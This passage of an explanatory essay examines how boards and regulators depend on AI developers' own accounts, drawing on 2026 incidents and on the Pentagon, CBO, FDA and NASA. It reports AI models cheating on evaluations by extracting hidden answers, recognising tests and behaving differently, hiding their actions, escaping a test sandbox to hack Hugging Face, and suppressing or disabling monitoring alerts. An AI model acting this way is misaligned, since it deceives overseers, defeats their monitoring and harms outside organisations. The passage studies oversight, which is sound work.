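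The scores measure what companies had written down. A firm may have an effective internal audit department that its framework never mentions, or a risk officer whom everyone ignores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged this. They also acknowledged that scoring involves judgement and that they recorded whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. The companies have since changed some of the texts. Google DeepMind, for example, added its short section on governance in April 2026.

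### What outside rules add

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks". Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation.

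Under these rules, regulators, and in California the public, learn how a company claims to make its decisions. Directors may benefit indirectly, since the threat of a fine gives them a reason to ask whether staff followed the framework. But as Stelling and colleagues describe them, neither set of rules gives directors test results from another source. Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks may also encourage them to use vague wording, since a company that promises to "consider" a pause is unlikely to break that promise by continuing.

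According to GovAI, lawmakers also used the developers' own frameworks as a foundation for the EU and California rules and for New York's RAISE Act. This probably made the rules more practical, but it also means the companies' ideas about what a framework should contain influenced the standards that now apply to them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. Its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

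Illinois' SB 315 deals with annual audits, and the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, covers external auditors and a board committee. An auditor can give directors a second account of whether staff followed the rules. But directors considering a release in March will not have a report that the auditor delivers in December. Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review about once a year, but that review examines whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions about risk were right. A board committee gives some directors more time to study a report, but it adds no evidence unless it can obtain some itself.

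### One model, three scores

An overseer with an independent test result can still depend on how the tester scored it. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The result for Sol depended on how METR counted cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

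Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 70% if the tester counts it as success, and 57% (four out of seven) if the tester discards the tasks on which the model cheated. The model completes tasks of this length more than half the time under the last two rules but not under the first.

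The differences for Sol were much larger.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of work, and the highest is nearly seven weeks at 40 hours a week. METR also had no data left on several of the longest and most informative tasks after it discarded the attempts with cheating, which helps explain the very wide interval in the second row.

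None of these scoring rules suits every purpose. An overseer who wants to know whether the model can do honest engineering work should count cheating as failure. For an overseer worried about cyberattacks, the model's ability to find and exploit a weakness in the test is useful evidence. A summary could truthfully give either "about 11 hours" or "more than 270 hours", and an overseer would probably react very differently to the two.

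METR published all three estimates but considered none robust. It still concluded that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Because the outside evaluator's own measurement was unreliable, the developer's results carried more weight.

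### Evidence produced by AI systems

AI systems now produce some of the evidence about AI systems. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed computer systems where it trains new models, and it monitors most uses of its frontier models. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings for its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research is led by its model Claude.

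Companies use AI reviewers because people cannot read everything that thousands of running programs write. People can check a random sample, which will reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If an AI reviewer wrongly clears one serious problem in every 1,000 records, a person who rereads 100 of them has only about a 10% chance of finding one. A reviewer that is similar to the model it reviews may also make the same mistakes.

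In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic discusses a more serious possibility, that once AI can automate AI research, it might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and also be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends that developers then apply very high standards of evidence and consider carefully whether a model could have altered the results they rely on.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. In its framework, OpenAI defines "sandbagging" as results that differ significantly from how a model would perform under real conditions. OpenAI proposes finding a test method that overcomes the problem or, if that fails, assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's abilities.

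Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 72% of models are safe and that a test passes every safe model and catches 80% of unsafe ones. The safety officer requires a 90% chance of safety, and a model that passes has a 93% chance of being safe. Suppose also that a fifth of unsafe models recognise the test and behave well during it. The test then catches only 64% of unsafe models. Out of 1,000 models, 720 safe ones and about 101 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes has only an 88% chance of being safe. The officer should refuse to approve it, but she will approve it if nobody knows that some models recognise the test.

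The development team may also lack the evidence the safety officer needs, so she can't always get it by asking them. The museum's curator understood his own research and chose what to tell the director, but a team can report every result honestly and still be wrong about its model.

Developers can look for signs of this in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's bad behaviour, including its attempts to conceal its actions. METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

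METR warned that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since the models might be safer or might have learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, pre-release tests cannot show which is true, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

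## What happened when AI overseers relied on developers' accounts?

### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, its nonprofit board had legal control of the company and could have delayed the launch. Helen Toner, then a director, later said on a podcast that the board did not know about ChatGPT until it was public. *OpenAI board defends CEO Sam Altman against allegations made by former members* (D'Cruze, 2024) reports that she accused Altman, the chief executive, of withholding information, misrepresenting the company's activities and failing to disclose that he owned the OpenAI startup fund. She also said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

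Staff may not have thought of the launch as a matter for the board, since ChatGPT added a chat window to a type of model that OpenAI already sold to software developers. The claim about safety processes is more serious, because directors will eventually read about a new product in the news but have no particular reason to ask again about a safety check that was wrongly described to them.

The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to quit, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, left the board. The directors had the right to remove him and believed they had good reasons, but they could not make the decision last.

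In May 2024, the new board replied that it had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of nearly daily contact. This is evidence of how he treated the new directors after a crisis over his candour, but only weak evidence of what he had told the old ones. Directors also cannot tell, even from frequent contact, what a chief executive has left out.

The new board also relied on a review by an outside law firm, WilmerHale. D'Cruze reported that the review concluded the dismissal was not linked to the speed of AI development or to statements made to investors or partners. This doesn't contradict Toner's main complaint, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts to tell it the truth, even if it hasn't found any particular product unsafe.

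In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker reported on memos that OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, had compiled about Sam Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarises their findings. Farrow and Marantz called the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", and some directors saw them as proof that Altman could not be trusted.

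If this is right, the board had at least one source of information besides Altman, because some of his senior colleagues disagreed with him. But both men later founded rival AI companies, and no court has tested the memos' allegations. A director reading the memos would have had to decide whom to believe, with little way to check either side's account.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, which use software tools with little human direction, in a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Hundreds of these agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigation suggested that they were looking for the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity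 failures* (2026).

The table lists the events in order, based mainly on Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face for about two and a half days |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous agent attacked it, without knowing whose. OpenAI gets in touch to ask if it is affected |
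| 19 | OpenAI discovers an attack on its own internal software store and starts revoking stolen credentials |
| 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, hears that they are already revoked, and realises that both companies are dealing with the same incident |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to recognise its part in it, and then told the public within about a day. The victim noticed the attack first. OpenAI's leaders had the right to stop the tests at any time, but during the attack they apparently did not know there was anything to stop. A veto over releases would not have helped either, because the agents did the damage during an internal test.

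This differs from the Challenger case, in which engineers knew about the danger and their superiors did not. But someone at OpenAI may have had an earlier chance to notice a problem. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) implies that staff saw the signs, while California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI "ignored or missed" them. If staff saw the signs and carried on, telling a senior overseer might have prevented the attack. If nobody looked at them, OpenAI needed better monitoring more than better reporting.

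An outside review could have helped settle this, but OpenAI asked the reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

OpenAI reported in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe. CyberScoop reported that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Developers have a good reason to remove some protections in a test, since they can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to, but this doesn't justify leaving the model unmonitored during the test.

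Axios reported that the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. Having the credentials does not mean that they interfered with the tool. In October, however, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A director who is told there were no alerts would then need to know whether the agents had behaved well or had switched the alerts off.

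OpenAI has since promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. That would be much faster than nine days, but only for problems the monitoring detects.

OpenAI took longer to explain the attack than to admit it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report from a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. Eight days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed report with the short update OpenAI had added. OpenAI's 37-page report appeared on 26 August, five weeks after the announcement. A careful investigation takes time, and an earlier account might have been wrong, but until the report appeared, anyone deciding whether OpenAI should keep testing similar models had to rely largely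 on what the company chose to say.

### Incidents that came to light later

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data there. OpenAI's admission was part of a wave of similar ones that followed the Hugging Face revelations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The public therefore learned of the June intrusion at least three weeks after it happened. OpenAI may have known in June and kept quiet, or it may have discovered the intrusion only when the July attack made it search its records.

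On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest tests took place in April, three to four months before the disclosure. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

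These companies sometimes depended on others for information too. ITPro traced the configuration errors behind incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to an outside testing firm, Irregular. If a developer hires a contractor to build a closed test environment and takes the contractor's word that it is closed, the board is relying on a company that is relying on someone else. Kennedy was in a similar position when he relied on the Joint Chiefs' second-hand view of the Cuban exiles.

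Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies often disclosed these escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". The framework could shorten the time between discovering an incident and disclosing it, but most of the gap in July came before discovery, and the framework cannot shorten that part.

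### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has the legal power to investigate OpenAI and ask a court to restrain it. He served the company with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance.

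The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its tests, while breaking its own internal policies and continuing experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The complaint blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

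IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents, which are not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The real number may also be higher, because OpenAI can report only the incidents it noticed. If its monitoring caught 90% of them, the total would be about 89, and if it caught half, about 160. A company with poor monitoring would report fewer incidents and look safer, so the figure can't be used to rank OpenAI against its rivals.

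Bonta and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has told him. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described some of the incidents to outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not stonewalled it. He added that OpenAI had not identified another incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, Myrow reported.

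The count matters to the state even without the details, because in Dye's model silence protects a firm only while others are unsure whether it has anything to disclose. Once OpenAI gave a number, Bonta knew there were dozens of incidents the public had not heard about. He could treat missing details as bad news, although OpenAI might have withheld some for security reasons. He cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the records.

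In its response to the suit, OpenAI did not deny that its models had misbehaved. Pusateri told the Associated Press that California appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports, its stronger safeguards and its work on detecting agents that depart from instructions. Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his claim that other laboratories had identified the problem, but they do not refute the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its own tests. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

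California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order to monitor agents more closely might matter more than the penalties.

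Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case's discovery process, in which each side can demand documents from the other, might yield a fuller account of what happened. The state would no longer have to depend on summaries that OpenAI chose to give it, although it would still need experts who could read the records. If the two sides settle before a trial, the public may learn much less.

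### Three dismissed researchers

Employees can tell an overseer things that a chief executive leaves out, but a company can restrict what they say and to whom. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, over their handling of sensitive information. The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

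Balesni and Korbak had worked on keeping a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, open to monitoring. During the summer, some people in the industry were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less of it down. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a proposal for companies to agree not to use designs that would hide this reasoning. Balesni said he had discussed it with a member of OpenAI's board and a senior executive. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

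On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI investigated the leak and asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Its security officers saw that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers a week later.

OpenAI said that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI's public statement referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

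The researchers denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and said they had never received a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled. Greenblatt denied leaking to The Information. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had told her she was losing her job for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and had then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

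Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, an outsider can't tell whether the company punished a leak or removed critics. OpenAI has good reason to keep a model's design secret, because a rival could copy it. Anthropic likewise told its employees not to share model designs with METR, even though it gave METR broad access to its systems. But the design also determines whether people will be able to monitor the next model, so a document that describes it can be both a trade secret and a safety warning.

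Balesni's proposal had reached at least one director before he lost his job. In October, he, Korbak and Wang wrote to OpenAI's board, urging the company to work with independent safety organisations and warning that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gave the directors an account that did not come from management. But to judge the dismissals properly, the board would also have to examine the security team's evidence itself or ask someone independent to do so.

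The dismissals could reduce what overseers hear even if OpenAI was right to make them. Suppose an engineer thinks being dismissed would be 20 times as bad for her as having her warning heard would be good. She will speak only if she thinks the chance of dismissal is below 5%. If she cannot tell what her dismissed colleagues did wrong, she may put that chance at 10% and say nothing, even though she would never have leaked a secret. Clear rules on what employees may tell outside assessors, which Korbak has called for, would help her judge the risk and make real leaks easier to identify.

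### When OpenAI held back a model

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's board committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a release to be delayed, and had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, calls this limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to fulfil its oversight role. Asking for more data is more than rubber-stamping, but if the committee asks the developer, it still has to know which data to request and whether the answer is complete.

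In September 2026, OpenAI also gave up a valuable release because of its own tests. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An overseer who depends on a developer's tests will not always receive reassuring results, and a developer may sometimes act on a bad result before anybody outside knows about it.

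The timing may have made this decision easier. After the July attack, staff had good reason to look for agents that exceeded their instructions, and releasing another one would have been very damaging to OpenAI when several states were already investigating the company. OpenAI might respond differently to a danger that had not been in the news, or that would mainly harm other people years later.

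The decision is also weak evidence of how many dangerous models the tests miss. Suppose a company tests ten models and shelves one. Perhaps one model was unsafe and the tests caught it, or three were unsafe and the tests missed two. In both cases, the board sees nine good reports and one bad one. It could find out which case is true only if a released model caused harm or someone tested the nine approved models in another way.

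## Does an analytic staff of its own restore an overseer's control?

A board that cannot tell whether a developer's tests missed a dangerous model could hire people to retest the approved models. An analytic staff is a group of experts who work for the overseer rather than the side making the proposal. Governments have used such staffs for decades to check generals, budget officials, drug companies and spacecraft engineers.

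### What a staff adds and what it costs

Suppose the museum director hires an assistant who halves her cost of learning about exhibitions. This reverses the earlier doubling of her cost, so the curator's share of the choices falls from 77% back to 45%. The assistant may also know which studies a curator normally carries out, making it harder for the curator to hide a bad result by letting the director think he never did the study.

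A staff can also write options. In the budget example, the overseer wanted 4 but accepted 8 because refusing would have left her with 0. If her staff had a workable budget of 3 ready and she had the right to adopt it, she would accept nothing above 5. The proposer would then have to make her a better offer, even if she never used the staff's budget.

However, the curator reacts to the assistant by doing less research, so the assistant is worth at most 0.002 to the director. If he barely adjusts his effort, as subordinates did in the card experiments, the assistant is worth about 0.054. People outside the museum gain more clearly, because an exhibition that harms them becomes less likely. An overseer who bears none of that harm may therefore employ too few analysts, which is one reason for a law to require and fund them.

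The curator may also share less information. He already had a reason to withhold his old notes from the director, and an assistant who needs those notes is of little use unless she can demand them.

Finally, the staff may gain real authority. The director may be no better at judging her assistant's work than the curator's. If the assistant's favourite exhibition suits her 80% of the time and the curator's suits her 50% of the time, she does better to follow the assistant, but she still cannot judge what she approves. The assistant may also have aims of his own. If he expects blame for a disastrous exhibition but not for an empty gallery, he will tend to find reasons to reject proposals.

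### The Pentagon's systems analysts

From 1961, Robert McNamara built up a civilian staff that could challenge the options the armed services presented to him. Alain Enthoven, an economist from the RAND Corporation, became head of the staff's Office of Systems Analysis at 31, according to Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019). *How much is enough?*, Enthoven and Smith's later book about the office, has a chapter on why a defense secretary needs independent analysts.

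The analysts got most of their figures on costs and performance from the services, then recalculated the results under different assumptions. According to the defence scholar Clark Murdock, quoted in Acquisition Talk, their method used basic economics, such as marginal costs, and did not usually try to compute a single best answer. In the nuclear war plan, for example, each extra weapon aimed at a target cost as much as the one before but added less to the chance of destroying it.

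The office also drafted the memoranda in which McNamara proposed force levels to the president. The Joint Chiefs commented on the drafts, so officers had to respond to options that civilians had written.

In 1962, McNamara cancelled Skybolt, a nuclear missile that bombers were supposed to launch in flight. The Air Force wanted it, but its costs had risen, and his analysts argued that other missiles could destroy the same targets more cheaply. Their comparison of costs and targets did not include the harm to the alliance with Britain, which had been counting on Skybolt for its own nuclear force. The cancellation caused a diplomatic crisis that ended only when Kennedy offered Britain submarine-launched missiles.

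Military officers who joined the defense secretary's staff could bring expertise but still depended on the services for their careers. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent describes moving from the Air Force to the secretary's office in the summer of 1962. He became a brigadier general the next year, thanks partly to General Power, whose nuclear war plan the civilians were questioning. Another officer in his position might have gone easy on the Air Force, though this doesn't mean that Kent did.

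The systems analysts' influence also depended on McNamara. Melvin Laird, who became defense secretary under Richard Nixon, let the services draft their own proposals again and had the analysts review them.

The office's successors also prepare independent cost estimates for major weapons. A programme's managers want it approved, so they have a reason to be optimistic about its cost. In 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates restructured the F-35 fighter programme after independent estimators in the Pentagon predicted longer delays and higher costs than its managers had.

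### The Congressional Budget Office

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 so that it would no longer have to rely on the president's figures. The law entitles CBO to data from government departments. Its staff project spending and revenue assuming current laws stay in place, then estimate how a bill would change those amounts. CBO publishes its estimates but does not recommend how to vote.

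In 1993, President Bill Clinton proposed a national health insurance plan that his administration said would reduce the federal deficit by nearly $60 billion by 2000. In February 1994, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the plan would instead add more than $70 billion to the deficit. Congress never passed the plan. The estimate had weakened it there, but insurers and many employers also opposed it.

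The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cannot make Congress wait for its figures. In May 2017, the House of Representatives passed a bill to replace much of Obama's health insurance law before CBO had finished its estimate for the final version.

### The Food and Drug Administration's reviewers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. A company must submit the results for individual patients as well as its own analysis, so FDA statisticians can repeat the analysis and try other methods.

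In 2000, a medical journal published six months of trial results suggesting that the painkiller celecoxib caused fewer serious ulcers than older drugs. The FDA's reviewers had the data for the whole, longer trial, and the advantage had largely disappeared by the end. The agency refused to remove the standard ulcer warning from the label.

Reviewers can also use a company's own data to test its argument. Sarepta, the maker of the gene therapy Elevidys, compared treated boys with untreated patients from outside its trial. Citeline's *Sarepta's External Controls Analysis Weakened By Elevidys Placebo Data Comparison* reports that an FDA statistician then compared those outside patients with the trial's placebo group and found that the placebo group had done better. Suppose the treated and placebo groups both lose 1 point on a test of movement, while the outside patients lose 3. Comparing the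 treated group with the outside patients would suggest that the drug saved 2 points, even though it had no effect.

Elevidys reached the market anyway. Peter Marks, who led the responsible FDA centre, twice overruled his reviewers, first to approve the treatment and then to approve it for more patients, as PharmaVoice reported. He argued that the agency needed flexibility with drugs for rare diseases. He had the reviewers' evidence, so the disagreement was about how to act on it.

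In another case, the FDA's own reviewers prevailed over an outside panel that had opposed approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, and the agency approved it. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*, internal documents showed that the reviewers had worked hard to dispute the panel's conclusions. The panel had provided the FDA with a second opinion, but the agency's staff then advised it on how much weight to give that opinion.

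### NASA's engineering and safety centre

NASA created its Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, after the Columbia inquiry found that the shuttle's safety staff depended on the programme they were checking. The centre brings together specialists from across the agency and can run its own tests and analysis.

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule developed helium leaks and thruster problems while taking two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA had to decide whether the astronauts should return in it. Engineers spent weeks trying to reproduce the thruster problems on the ground in New Mexico, according to CSIS's *Why Hasn't Starliner Returned?*, and NASA asked independent propulsion experts to review the data. Boeing trusted its own model of how the thrusters would wear out, according to Space.com's *'There was some tension in the room', NASA says*.

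NASA decided on 24 August to bring the capsule back empty. SpacePolicyOnline reported that all the NASA organisations polled, including the Engineering and Safety Center, favoured this. The agency said the uncertainty and the lack of agreement among experts did not meet its safety requirements. In the Challenger and Columbia cases, by contrast, engineers felt they needed to prove the danger.

The capsule landed safely in September, but that doesn't show that the risk had been acceptable. The centre was only one of several groups NASA consulted, so its separate influence is unclear. NASA also had a good alternative, because the astronauts could wait on the station for a SpaceX capsule. SpaceNews traced the agency's greater caution to changes after Columbia, including new independent technical authorities. Ken Bowersox, who helped make the Starliner decision, had been on the station when Columbia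 was lost.

NASA's safety advisory panel praised the decision but criticised parts of the process, according to The Spokesman-Review.

### Do independent forecasts reduce errors?

CBO publishes evaluations of its own errors. CBO (2025) compares its economic forecasts, some going back to 1976, with those of the administration and private forecasters. In earlier editions, CBO found that its forecasts had been about as accurate as those of the other two. CBO (2026) compares its budget projections for 2025 with the outcome, after removing the effects of laws that Congress passed after the projections.

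Critics have used this record against the office. RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) points out that CBO's revenue projections from 1983 to 2024 were off by 6% on average, and that it underestimated corporate tax receipts by 25% in 2022. These errors are large, but Congress would need to know whether another forecaster would have done better.

A recent disagreement shows how hard it is to tell who forecasts better. In September 2025, CBO expected the economy to grow by about 1.8% a year after 2026, while the president's budget office expected about 3%, according to CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*. Most outside forecasters were closer to CBO. After five years at these rates, the administration's economy would be about 6% larger than CBO's. Tax revenue would differ by roughly the same proportion, which is no more than CBO's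 average error, so a single outcome would be little evidence either way.

CBO may also improve the administration's forecasts even if its own are no more accurate. A president's economists know that CBO will publish a rival figure and may be more careful as a result. The two forecasting records would then be similar partly because CBO exists.

Comparing countries with and without such a body avoids some of this difficulty. A fiscal council is an independent public body that assesses a government's budget plans, and often its forecasts. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues counted 54 at the end of 2024 (*Fiscal Council Dataset*, 2025). Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues compared the forecasts of 27 European Union countries before and after each had a council, adjusting for changes that affected all countries in the same year (*Independent Fiscal Councils*, 2018).

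They found that errors in forecasting the budget balance before interest payments were about 1.1 percentage points of GDP smaller when a country had a council. The effect is large, about two-thirds of the average error, but very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 2.3 points to a slight worsening. They found no clear effect on the accuracy of growth forecasts. Their explanation is that many banks and international bodies publish growth forecasts, whereas governments have much less competition in forecasting their own budgets. An overseer's staff may therefore help most where nobody else can check the informed side.

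Beetsma and colleagues also found that governments with stricter borrowing limits made more optimistic budget forecasts. A government that expects to break a limit can appear to comply by predicting higher revenue. Thresholds in AI safety frameworks could create a similar temptation, since a developer can avoid costly safeguards by judging that its model falls just below one.

Countries with fiscal councils kept about 1 percentage point of GDP closer to their limits on spending and deficits. The link was no longer statistically significant once Beetsma and colleagues accounted for forecast errors, so councils may work largely by making it harder to hide a deficit in a forecast.

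None of this proves that the councils caused the improvement. A government that creates one may already have decided to budget more carefully. Many European councils date from the years after the debt crisis, when forecast errors would probably have shrunk anyway in the countries hit hardest. EU rules required many governments to set up councils, which makes it less likely that only careful governments have them. But the sample was too small to show whether the required councils worked as well as those that countries chose to create.

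Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026), in *Does oversight pay off?*, used a larger sample of 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. They estimated the effect of councils by using differences in when countries introduced them, and found smaller errors in forecasts of revenue, spending and growth. This strengthens the case for a causal effect, although a country may introduce a council alongside other reforms.

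### Does a better-staffed legislature restrain a president?

In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, Bolton and Thrower (2016) examined executive orders, which American presidents use to direct government agencies without a new law. They argued that a legislature with few staff has to pass vague laws, which leave the president free to act alone, while one with more staff can write detailed laws and check what he does.

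In 1914, the committees of Congress had just over 300 staff, and Congress often borrowed experts from the agencies it oversaw. A 1946 law gave each committee up to four professional staff of its own, and the number of committee staff nearly doubled by 1950.

Before 1945, presidents issued 55% more orders a year when the opposing party controlled at least one chamber of Congress. From 1945 to 2013, they issued 10% fewer in those circumstances. Bolton and Thrower also estimated the relationship directly, with S as the number of committee staff:

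effect of an opposing Congress = 1.68 − 0.24 ln(S)

The formula estimates the effect of an opposing Congress on the logarithm of the number of orders. With 300 staff, it predicts that a president will issue about 36% more orders under an opposing Congress. The difference disappears at about 1,100 staff, and with 2,500 staff the formula predicts about 18% fewer orders.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The president faced an opposing Congress in only six years before 1945, and Bolton and Thrower had to estimate the staff figures for many years, including every year from 1936 to 1946. They got similar results with a measure of political distance that varied more from year to year. But Congress gained other powers in the same period. A 1935 law required the government to publish executive orders, and a 1946 law required agencies to announce many rules and invite comments before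 adopting them. Presidents may also have switched from orders to memoranda, which are harder to count.

Knowledge may not be enough to restore Congress's control if Congress cannot act on it. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019), in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems*, argued that presidents and governors hold back from acting alone when an opposing legislature can retaliate, and are freer to do so when parties are polarised and majorities are small.

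### Objections to separate staffs

A staff may still depend on the people it is checking, because they supply its data. The Pentagon's analysts used the services' figures, and CBO needs information from the departments. Even the FDA reanalyses trials the company designed, so it cannot study side effects that nobody recorded. A right to raw data solves only part of this problem. NASA could also run thrusters on the ground, which gave it evidence independent of Boeing's model. The FDA can ask for changes to a trial before it begins or require another one afterwards.

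Military officers also complained that systems analysis favoured whatever analysts could count. They thought young civilians with cost tables were overriding combat experience, which is hard to put into numbers. The Skybolt decision gives the complaint some support. A staff can worsen this bias if its overseer already gives too little weight to soft information, as the loan approvers in the Argentine bank may have done.

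The analysts could reply that professional judgement had its own biases, since each service tended to favour its own weapons. They also tried several assumptions to expose guesses, including their own. But a defense secretary who saw only the final table would not learn which guesses mattered most. The services responded by building up their own analytic offices, and the two sides then argued over whose numbers were better.

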